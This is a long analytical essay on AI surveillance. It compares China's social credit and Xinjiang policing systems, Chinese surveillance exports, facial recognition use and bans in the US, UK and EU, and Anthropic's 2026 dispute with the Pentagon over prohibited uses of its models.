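While the EU was debating its ban, governments at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" (*Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that all 193 member states, including China, adopted the recommendation in November 2021. English-language media scoffed at China's signature, according to Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021). The United States, not a member at the time, only observed the negotiations.

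Governments added the sentence on social scoring to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The experts' version, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has a paragraph on choosing AI methods that does not mention scoring. Member states could comment until the end of 2020, and by June 2021 the paragraph included the sentence. Legal scholarship credits Germany and Italy with proposing it and holds that they had China in mind. The official record, UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), does not name a proposer. It lists several governments that recorded objections to other passages, including Russia, Iran, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China.

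China gave up little by agreeing. The recommendation does not define social scoring, and at Russia's request it tells states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, called such technologies invasive without naming a country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Beijing had already curbed the city scores, so it could also say, with some justification, that its social credit system was not what the sentence described.

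That defence does not work for the rest of the sentence, which also rejects mass surveillance. China's Project Sharp Eyes aims at full video coverage of key public spaces, Brussee writes. China signed the text while running this project, so it was not treating the text as a constraint. Its signature is therefore poor evidence that it had no social scoring to give up, and the evidence for that lies in how the system works.

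### Does an imaginary target matter?

Critics of the European ban can say that it guards against something China never built. They are largely right about China, and the first premise of the warning argument fails in the form that most people had in mind. The removal check from the opening section tests how much of the case for the ban depends on that premise. Without China, the case still includes the Dutch families and a Polish system that profiled unemployed people to decide what support they would get. The Polish authorities abandoned that system after it was found unconstitutional. Europe had enough bad scoring of its own to justify a law on the subject, whatever first drew lawmakers' attention to it.

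The complaint that Europe could already deal with these cases is harder to answer. A Dutch court declared SyRI, another government system for detecting fraud, unlawful in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The Polish system was struck down under Poland's constitution, and privacy law applied to SCHUFA. But these remedies came after the systems were in use. The AI Act bans the sale of prohibited systems as well as their use, so authorities can step in before anyone has a score, which would have mattered a great deal to the Dutch families. It also covers unfair treatment that has nothing to do with race, sex or the other grounds in discrimination law.

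The ban adds less in practice than it could because it is hard to tell what it forbids. Whether two contexts are related and whether a treatment is proportionate are usually matters of degree, and the European Commission repeatedly leaves both to case-by-case assessment. A cautious welfare agency may therefore give up a useful and lawful tool, while a bolder one may decide that its data are relevant and carry on.

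Since 2021, China's planners have instead published a national catalogue of the data that may enter public credit records. Kuo lists twelve types, including court rulings, contract performance and honours for honesty. European law similarly specifies the kinds of financial information a lender may consider for consumer credit, but it has no such list for scoring in general. A catalogue makes the rules easier to follow but does not make them fair, and a citizen who objects to an entry still needs a court that can overrule the officials who wrote it.

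The ban's imaginary target may have distracted from real surveillance. Brussee warned in his response to the draft that a focus on machine-made social scores hides much more invasive Chinese surveillance. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* criticized the Commission's draft in 2021 for lacking UNESCO's language against mass surveillance. European lawmakers did not ignore the subject, since the adopted Act limits live facial recognition by police. But Europeans who know China mainly through the social credit score have learned little about the cameras and police databases the Chinese state uses to watch people.

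## What is known about AI surveillance in China and its export

Researchers have far better evidence for China's police cameras and databases than anyone ever had for a citizen score. The evidence comes from purchasing records, a police app that investigators reverse-engineered, leaked lists of detainees, and interviews with people who had lived under the system. Each source has gaps. Purchasing records, for example, show what police bought but not how they used it.

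### Cameras and face matching

Chinese police forces buy much of their equipment under contracts that the Ministry of Finance keeps in a database. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of them, police or other security bodies bought from companies that make face recognition software. Some of these contracts were part of national camera programmes such as Skynet and Peaceful City. In August 2018, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a face recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, close to the province's population.

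The same agencies bought an average of 2,118 high-resolution cameras per quarter in each prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding counties). The total across all the prefectures and quarters in the study is about 17 million. That figure leaves out cameras that shops, schools and housing estates bought for themselves, so it is not a national total. The contracts also do not show how many cameras still work, how many feed face-matching software, or what officers do when the software finds a match.

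### The data platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented system operates in Xinjiang, the north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about residents and flags those it rates as a possible threat. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, built it. Human Rights Watch (2018), an international campaign group, first described the platform using official documents and witness accounts. Two witnesses had seen it produce lists of people for police to round up.

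Over the following year the group's researchers took apart the mobile app that officials used to connect to the platform. The app contained the forms and categories that officials had to work with, so its code shows what the system's designers were looking for. Human Rights Watch (2019) found that it worked roughly as follows:

1. Sensors and officials collect data. The platform tracks phones, vehicles and identity cards, and monitors electricity use and petrol stations. Officials add details such as blood type, height, "religious atmosphere" and political affiliation.
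2. The platform flags whatever its rules treat as suspicious, such as a driver who buys petrol for somebody else's car, a phone that has dropped out of contact, or a trip abroad that lasted too long.
3. The app tells an official to investigate. The official may question the person or their relatives, and may search the phone for any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks.
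4. Officials decide whether the case needs police action, which can end in detention.
5. Checkpoints use the platform's threat levels to restrict movement. One man whom police had just released from detention set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall, and the police advised him to stay away from public places.

Most of these flags are simple rules that need little or no AI. EFF, an American digital rights group, also found that the app had a face recognition function that relied on Face++, a commercial service. The function's presence in the code does not prove that officers used it.

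In 2020 Human Rights Watch (2020) published its analysis of the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom the platform had flagged and officials had then detained. The leaker was anonymous, so the researchers had to verify the file. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on the courts' public blacklist of people who evade judgments. The entry for a woman the researchers call Ms. T listed four calls from a foreign number, with their length in seconds, as the reason for suspicion. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister.

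Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, and even in those cases they alleged no act of violence. Other people were on the list because they had recited the Quran, worn a veil, travelled to another city, repeatedly switched off their phones or belonged to a generation that officials distrusted. China's foreign ministry called the report "not worth refuting", according to Rappler, and did not address its contents.

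An official who had worked with the platform told the researchers that superiors set arrest quotas, and that he and his colleagues then detained people almost at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, when the platform was sending more checks than they could carry out, they asked leading questions and marked the checks as done. He is a single anonymous witness, but the mixture of trivial reasons on the list fits his account. It also bears on the dispute between the warning and contrast arguments over whether the danger lies in the equipment or in the lack of restraint on its users. The platform flagged more suspects than police could have found by hand, and the quotas led officials to detain them, apparently without prosecutors or courts having any say.

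Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people officials detained. The group's 2019 report cited credible estimates of up to one million. The UN human rights office concluded in its assessment of the region (OHCHR 2022) that a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention occurred between 2017 and 2019, but it could not confirm a total. Researchers using leaked documents estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of ethnic minority adults in certain counties had spent time in some form of detention. The government refused to give a figure, saying that people were "continuously coming and going" from what it called vocational training centres. It now says the centres have closed, which the UN office could not verify either. The UN office was more guarded about the technology than about the detentions, and attributed its descriptions of the cameras and face recognition to others' reports.

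It is also uncertain how far the platform has spread. The company that built it won a nearly $43 million contract to build a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. The researchers could not find out how police there use the system.

### Does the technology prevent protest?

The Xinjiang evidence shows what the state did to people with its data, but not whether surveillance helps protect a government from protest. *AI-tocracy*, the study by four economists that counted the police contracts, is the most careful attempt to find out. It tested for a loop in which unrest leads police to buy face recognition, face recognition reduces later unrest, and the purchases help Chinese companies develop more software.

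They combined three sets of data. The first was a list of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a project that logs events from news reports around the world. Because censorship could distort this record, they compared it with counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, and found similar levels. The second set was the police contracts, and the third was the software that 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies had registered with the government, as the law requires.

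To test whether unrest leads to purchases, they estimated an equation of this form:

*police AI purchases next quarter = b × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls*

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as the wealth of Shanghai, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country. The number of interest, b, was about 0.20. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by a fifth of a standard deviation. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it.

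Something else, such as a local crisis that angered people and worried police, might still have driven both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore used weather as a source of chance variation in unrest. Weather affects whether a protest goes ahead, by keeping people at home or making hardship worse, but it has little direct connection with a police force's software budget. From 18 measures such as rain, thunder and visibility, a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, particularly on days when unrest occurred elsewhere in China. Using only the part of unrest that these combinations predicted, the economists found a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38. The method would fail if weather also changed police spending by another route, such as a bad harvest that cut tax revenue, but controlling for local income and revenue made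 no real difference.

The second link, from purchases to less unrest, is harder to test. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. The authors wrote that they "cannot directly estimate the effect", as MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* also noted. Instead they asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in places where police already owned more of the technology:

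*unrest = b₁ × AI already bought + b₂ × protest weather + b₃ × (protest weather × AI already bought) + effects and controls*

A negative b₃ means that the technology weakens the effect of the weather. In the basic version b₂ was 0.92 and b₃ was −0.23, so in a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the effect of protest weather fell by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, it fell by more than half. Cameras alone did not weaken the effect, and neither did AI that banks, schools or hospitals had bought, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect better-run local government.

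This is still the weakest of the three links. Unlike the weather, the stock of police AI does not vary by chance, and forces that bought more of it may also have become tougher in ways not recorded in the data. The economists found that adding police hiring to the equation barely changed the result. In the basic version, b₃ was also only weakly distinguishable from zero, though controlling for local population made it clearer.

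Economists studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than usual. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies that won contracts from other government bodies in equally restless places gained less, so having the state as a customer does not fully explain the increase. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of data for training their software. The companies with police contracts were also more likely to start exporting.

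The economists acknowledge that most of the new products were small advances on existing technology. They also warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression. AI is one part of the state's coercive power, along with police officers, prisons and censors. The findings also concern face recognition, mostly before 2020, so they provide little evidence on whether repression helps China build the general-purpose models at the centre of the race argument. They do undermine the idea that an authoritarian government must choose between control and innovation.

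### Language models in policing and censorship

Chinese agencies have since begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes this use. For the report, the researchers tested how Chinese models handled 200 politically sensitive images. ASPI reports that image censorship operates at several layers of these systems. Earlier research had looked almost entirely at text. This is the report's firmest finding because other researchers can repeat a test like this.

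The report also describes AI throughout the criminal justice system, from policing to courts. Its examples include tools to predict demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates, according to *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily test a system inside a prison, and software meant to read inmates' moods may not work. It could cause serious harm whether or not it works, because guards may act on a wrong reading as readily as on a right one.

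The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that covers similar claims, including that AI helps judges by recommending sentences. Its entry *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) classes the underlying article as background information because the article described continuing practices and no specific incident. The evidence on courts and policing so far is similarly limited. It is stronger on agencies' adoption of these tools than on what happened to particular people as a result.

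Fergus Ryan, who co-wrote the report, went further in a CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). The image test supports the claim that models hide politically sensitive material, but it did not measure whether this changes what Chinese users believe. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, sponsored the research, as it announced in *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025). Other researchers need to confirm the findings, particularly those about policing, though the sponsorship does not make them wrong.

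### Does China export digital authoritarianism?

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to monitor, censor or repress its people, and the spread of such methods abroad. People who accuse China of exporting it may mean only that Chinese companies sell surveillance equipment to repressive governments. Often they also mean that Beijing wants those governments to become more like its own, or that the equipment has that effect.

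The sales are well established. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote *AI-tocracy*, counts 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. The economists first confirmed 313 deals in the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. They then used software to look for possible deals in the websites and press coverage of the companies involved, and of 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database, and had people check the results.

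China had the most deals. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article on the ASPI report that calls China "the world's largest exporter of AI powered surveillance technology", which is correct by this count. But China accounted for only 15% of the deals, compared with 13% for the United States, and the two countries differ more in their customers than in their number of deals.

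| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deals, 2008–2021 | 250 | 215 |
| Countries supplied, among the 100 largest economies | 83 | 57 |
| Average number of deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average number of deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Added likelihood of selling surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies, compared with other advanced technology | 22 percentage points | About zero |
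| More sales to autocracies and weak democracies in years of unrest | Yes | No |

The economists sorted countries with a standard index of how democratic a government is. They compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and genetic technology, because some pairs of countries trade more than others in everything. China did not export disproportionately to autocracies in any of the other goods. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5 for other countries. But autocracies and weak democracies buy nearly as much of it as their wealth would predict, while they buy less of other advanced technology.

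They also bought more from China in years when they had more domestic unrest, with no sign that purchases were rising beforehand. The estimate is barely statistically significant, but the economists found no such pattern in mature democracies or in China's other advanced exports. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments were buying tools of control when they felt threatened.

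None of this shows what the Chinese government intends. It may subsidise such sales as part of its foreign policy, but the economists had no data to test that. Countries that received Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology, which counts against one version of the idea. Chinese companies might also sell to autocracies because American companies refuse to. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced restrictions on such sales, the first in 2018, but Chinese deals already leaned towards autocracies before then, though less strongly.

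The data also include little about how buyers used the equipment. Most of the evidence for the deals comes from press releases and news reports, and the economists could find a price for only about 5% of them. A "smart city" contract may cover traffic cameras, a police command centre or both. Some buyers were private companies, and some of the systems ordered may never have worked.

The evidence that Chinese surveillance AI makes the countries that buy it less democratic is weaker still. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more of it in years of high unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. The economists think both the purchases and the decline probably result from governments tightening control, and do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain pattern for purchases from the United States, which is hard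 to reconcile with the idea that Chinese equipment spreads China's political system. In a comparison of 44 autocracies and weak democracies, one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. With so few cases, a few unusual countries could account for the difference.

Steven Feldstein, who compiled the original Carnegie index, puts more weight on demand from buyers. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, he argues that terrorism, insurgency, large refugee flows and rivalry with neighbours all lead governments to invest. By 2022, 97 countries were using AI surveillance, 52 of them democracies. Feldstein still gives China a large role, since state subsidies help its companies offer low prices, and two of them, Hikvision and Dahua, held nearly 40% of the world market for surveillance cameras. But he warns that a government's record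 on political freedom is a strong guide to whether it will abuse the technology.

Governments with money to spend usually avoid depending on a single supplier of surveillance technology. Saudi Arabia hired China's Huawei to build "safe cities", bought mass surveillance systems from the British arms manufacturer BAE, and uses face recognition cameras from Japan's NEC. Pakistan paid the Canadian company Sandvine $18.5 million for a system to monitor internet traffic. The trade data include an Israeli company's sale of investigative software to Brazil's federal police. Germany ranks second in smart city deals, with 124 to China's 158. American and European companies have also sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of the tools reached an organisation in Xinjiang. The United States has since restricted trade with certain Chinese companies over abuses there.

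These sales weaken the supply argument ("Do not equip China") when politicians extend it to Chinese exports and assume that fewer Chinese sales would mean less surveillance. A government that loses one supplier can often turn to another, although it may have to pay more or accept less suitable equipment. Sales restrictions would work better if the main exporting countries, including democracies, applied them together.

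Some buyers have seen little improvement in public safety. The Pakistani city of Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. People whom Feldstein consulted in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as "security theater", meant to intimidate but with no real effect on public safety. However, cameras that do little to reduce crime may still discourage dissent, which crime figures do not measure. Feldstein quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who judged rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad to be "thin to nonexistent". The trade study has since added evidence on who buys and when, but it did not test whether purchases abroad led to fewer protests, as the same researchers had done for purchases inside China.

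## Facial recognition and domestic surveillance in democracies

Democracies have bought a lot of surveillance AI, so arguments about whether one of them could become like China concern equipment that many already own. These arguments have centred on face recognition. The best-known one took place in San Francisco in May 2019, when the city's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city departments from using it.

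### San Francisco's ban and ITIF's reply

Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who championed the ban, made his case without China. "We can have security without being a security state," KQED quoted him as saying. Matt Cagle of the ACLU did bring up China, and Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF called the comparison silly. Neither man spelled out every step of his reasoning. With the missing steps added, the two arguments look like this:

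| Step | Warning argument (Cagle) | Contrast argument (Castro) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in China | The state uses face recognition to track and control people | The same, because no constitution protects people from the state |
| Whether the comparison fits | It fits, because the same technology could identify everyone at a protest or in a park | It does not, because Americans have strong constitutional protections |
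| What the policy would do | A ban would prevent the tracking | Safeguards would prevent it too, and a ban would cost police a useful tool |

Cagle and Castro agree about China. On the second step, Cagle describes what the equipment could do and Castro describes what the law would stop, so both can be right.

Castro should have given more support for his claim, because in 2019 the Supreme Court had never ruled on face recognition in public places. Federal oversight was also weak. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reports that half of Americans were already in a face database that police could search, and that congressional auditors had admonished the FBI in 2016 for failing to disclose how much it used the technology.

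He was more convincing when he said that a city could set rules for a risky tool without giving it up. The ban changed little in San Francisco at the time, because its police had stopped testing face recognition in 2017. Joel Engardio of Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, suggested a moratorium until the technology improved. Better accuracy would answer complaints about misidentification, but it would add to the worries of Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner who helped draft the ordinance. He told Mehrotra his biggest concern was that face recognition would "get too good", because an accurate system is better at following people.

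San Francisco's ban on facial recognition also started a debate in China. Chiu reports in *San Francisco's facial recognition ban sparks debate in China* that some people recalled their own run-ins with AI cameras, including one who had received a punishment by text message. Chinese citizens evidently had their own complaints, which neither side in San Francisco had mentioned.

### Zuckerberg and the race argument

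A year before the ban, face recognition came up in the US Senate as a matter of competition. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who feared that Congress would over-regulate, asked him which new laws would help and which would not.

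In CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg said that companies should explain simply how they use data and give people control over what they post. He also accepted "special consent" for sensitive features such as face recognition. But he said American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was arguing for a light rule and did not say how requiring consent would slow companies down.

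His premise that Chinese companies were strong rivals was sound. VentureBeat reported that SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, had just raised $600 million, and that its competitor Megvii had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a computer vision contest.

The premise that both countries wanted the same thing was weaker. Facebook used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photos, while the Chinese companies worked with the police. A consent rule for Facebook's users would not have affected the advantage those companies probably gained from police data. To match it, American companies would have needed the same access to police data, which the warning argument is meant to prevent.

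VentureBeat also reported a forecast by the futurist Amy Webb that China would surpass the rest of the world in AI by the end of 2018, which did not happen. Facebook voluntarily shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021, and competition between the United States and China has since moved to general-purpose models, for which face data matter little.

### Four things the comparison runs together

When people say that a democracy is becoming like China, they may mean that its police have similar surveillance tools, that its laws let police use them as freely, that its government has similar aims, or that the people it harms have as little recourse. A country can resemble China in one of these ways but not the others.

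The most important American case is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in spring 2025 for agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). According to Democracy Now!, an agent scans a person's face and the app searches 200 million images in several government databases. The person cannot refuse. The privacy group EPIC (2025), citing the department's own analysis, reports that DHS keeps the scan for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen.

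| | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Camera networks nationwide, face matching by many police forces, and pooled data on residents in Xinjiang | Mobile Fortify, plus separate police systems in states and cities | Live matching from police vans, and face-matching council cameras in some towns | Many police forces match recorded images; live matching is rare |
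| Legal authority | A 2021 privacy law allows face recognition in public places where public security requires it; police need no judge's approval | No federal law specifically on police face recognition; constitutional limits, agency rules, and some state and local bans | No dedicated law so far; general police powers, within human rights and data protection law | The AI Act bans live matching by police, except in listed cases that a judge or independent authority approves |
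| Purpose | Ordinary crime, and control of protest and of Uyghurs | Criminal investigation and, since 2025, immigration checks in the street | Finding people on watchlists, such as wanted suspects | For live matching, cases such as trafficking victims, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes |
| Remedy | Complaints to the authorities, and courts that answer to the Communist Party | Independent courts, for people who learn of a scan and can show harm | Courts and a data protection regulator, with a watchdog promised | Courts, and data protection and market surveillance authorities |

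The four columns differ least in technical capability. Legal authority varies widely, even among the democracies. British police can scan a crowd under their general powers, whereas German or French police would need a national law permitting it and, except in emergencies, prior approval.

The American and Chinese cases still differ greatly in purpose. Enforcing immigration law is a lawful aim that voters can reject at an election, while officials in Xinjiang detained people for reciting the Quran. The difference narrows if American agents use the same tools on their critics. Biometric Update, a trade news site, describes a report in which legal observers in Minnesota and Illinois said that agents had photographed them and their vehicles. A lawsuit in Maine alleges that DHS used Mobile Fortify to intimidate people who filmed arrests. No court had ruled on the allegation when the report came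 out.

Hungary went further in its written law in March 2025, when parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The EU's AI Act restricts live face matching more strictly than police searches of photographs after an event. The Hungarian law's purpose of punishing people for joining a peaceful march resembles Chinese practice more closely than any camera network does.

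The argument that democracies differ from China should be strongest on legal remedy, which in Britain has worked up to a point. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face South Wales Police had probably scanned twice, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the scanning unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed scanning. The ruling improved the rules but did not slow the spread of the technology. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result.

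Americans whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies may not know that agents used the system and may have no clear way to challenge the result, according to a report described by Biometric Update. Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, as saying that an ICE officer could disregard even a birth certificate "if the app says the person is an alien". If so, a citizen may be able to rely on a constitutional right only after an officer has detained them.

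### Do democracies drift?

Opponents of face recognition often argue that limited use will grow until it resembles China's. In this slippery-slope claim, they predict that agencies will use a tool for more and more purposes and that the safeguards will fail as that happens.

Mobile Fortify, the face-recognition app used by ICE and CBP, grew out of a system that Congress authorised to record foreigners as they entered and left the country. CBP limited how long it kept the data and let citizens opt out. Biometric Update reported that Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, arguing that the department had abandoned these limits when it moved face scanning from border posts to city streets. Vanderbilt Law School cites the lawsuit's estimate that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. DHS has said that the app has "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on access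 and retention. However, beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* quotes a finding by Wired that the department approved the app only after dropping its own privacy rules.

In early 2026 the app became part of a much larger operation, an immigration campaign that sent thousands of federal agents to Minnesota and led to 4,000 arrests, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), who are critics of the campaign, call face recognition integral to it in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, but do not say how many arrests began with a scan. In June *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox 2026) reported a plan to give an app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies.

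Congress has done little to stop this. DHS had not released a policy on Mobile Fortify despite requests from members. On 15 July 2026 two Democrats, Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson, held an unofficial "shadow hearing" without a committee's powers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026).

The coalition behind San Francisco's 2019 ban on face surveillance warned that the technology would entangle people with ICE (ACLU of Northern California, *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*). The city cannot bind federal agents, but the ban was still in the San Francisco Administrative Code in late 2025, and it bars city police from running face recognition apps on city phones.

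San Francisco police got around the city's facial recognition ban by asking other forces to run at least five face searches for them, according to a Washington Post finding reported in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, also from Biometric Update, reports that the police later admitted to six searches and blamed two officers for most of them. Secure Justice, a group that Hofer directs, sued, claiming that the problem was more widespread and that the police had withheld 42 required policies on surveillance equipment for four years.

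San Francisco's 2019 law prohibited the use of "any Face Recognition Technology". The current version covers the technology only on software and devices that the city issues, a change that let departments keep ordinary smartphones. A lawyer could now argue that the law doesn't cover a search on another force's computer. The Markup (2021) examined 17 bans around the country and found police elsewhere who said they could still use face recognition.

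Voters weakened the rest of the ordinance in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy on it, and keep using it unless the supervisors object. In the contrast argument, elections are among the restraints on surveillance, but voters worried about crime may use them to loosen the rules.

Audits have had some success. In May 2026 San Francisco police staff found that a regional intelligence centre had searched the city's licence plate database 299 times for federal or out-of-state agencies, and the department cut off the centre's access (Zhou, 2026, *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*). The searches had gone on for about a year, so frequent checks matter. In July the supervisors nevertheless voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page cleanup of the city code that reduced the city's own surveillance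 audits from once a year to once every five years (Mission Local, 2026).

There was a reasonable case for fewer checks, since the San Francisco Controller's Office (2025) had found that the 2019 law might be wasting staff time on close monitoring of low-risk tools. But the controller asked for oversight to match the risk, and a five-year gap between checks applies to dangerous tools as well. In October the city tightened its rules on licence plate cameras. A privacy advocate quoted in *San Francisco Tightens Flock Camera Rules, but Privacy Advocate Calls Changes 'Performative'* (Sturm, 2026) called the changes "performative", and similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches.

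The evidence supports the prediction that uses of facial recognition multiply, but it is less clear that safeguards always fail. They failed most completely at DHS, where the department that used the tool could also rewrite the limits on it. In New Orleans, secrecy was enough to get around the law. Limits lasted longer when one body set them and another had to follow them, as with San Francisco's ban and the British court ruling. None of these cases shows a democracy on a path to a Chinese system.

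### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the same dispute arose over general-purpose AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the sequence of events from a court opinion:

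- January: Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk".
- 6 March: The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

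On the day of the refusal, Amodei published his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He began by giving the fight against autocracies as the reason for Anthropic's military work. The company had put its models on classified networks, given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and lobbied for strong controls on chip exports. By these race and supply arguments, military AI is a duty.

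He then argued that if a strong military exists to defend democracy, AI should not be used in ways that undermine democracy, and he included mass domestic surveillance among those uses. His January essay had explicitly made the comparison with autocracies, but the February statement bases its objection to surveillance on American law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that such surveillance may be legal "only because the law has not yet caught up".

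His objection to surveillance directly challenges the contrast argument, because it denies that the country's restraints apply to the technology. The objection would stand unchanged without China, while the case for military AI would lose much of its urgency. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is different. He said that today's systems were too unreliable for them, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

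The department's position also has a democratic argument behind it. Elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes over part of that decision. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said at the time that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. Anthropic's clause would have added no restriction if Parnell was right that the law already forbids mass surveillance, but it would have prohibited something legal if Amodei was right about purchased data.

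Amodei wrote that the government had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to force the company to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that this threat implied Claude was essential to national security, while the risk label implied it was a danger. He added that the government had previously used the label only for adversaries of the United States. The government was thus using a measure against foreign threats to press a domestic company that was itself campaigning against China.

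Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to its systems.

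Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two rulings can stand together because they concern different powers. The surviving designation restricts the military's own use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The industry association CCIA also objected, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

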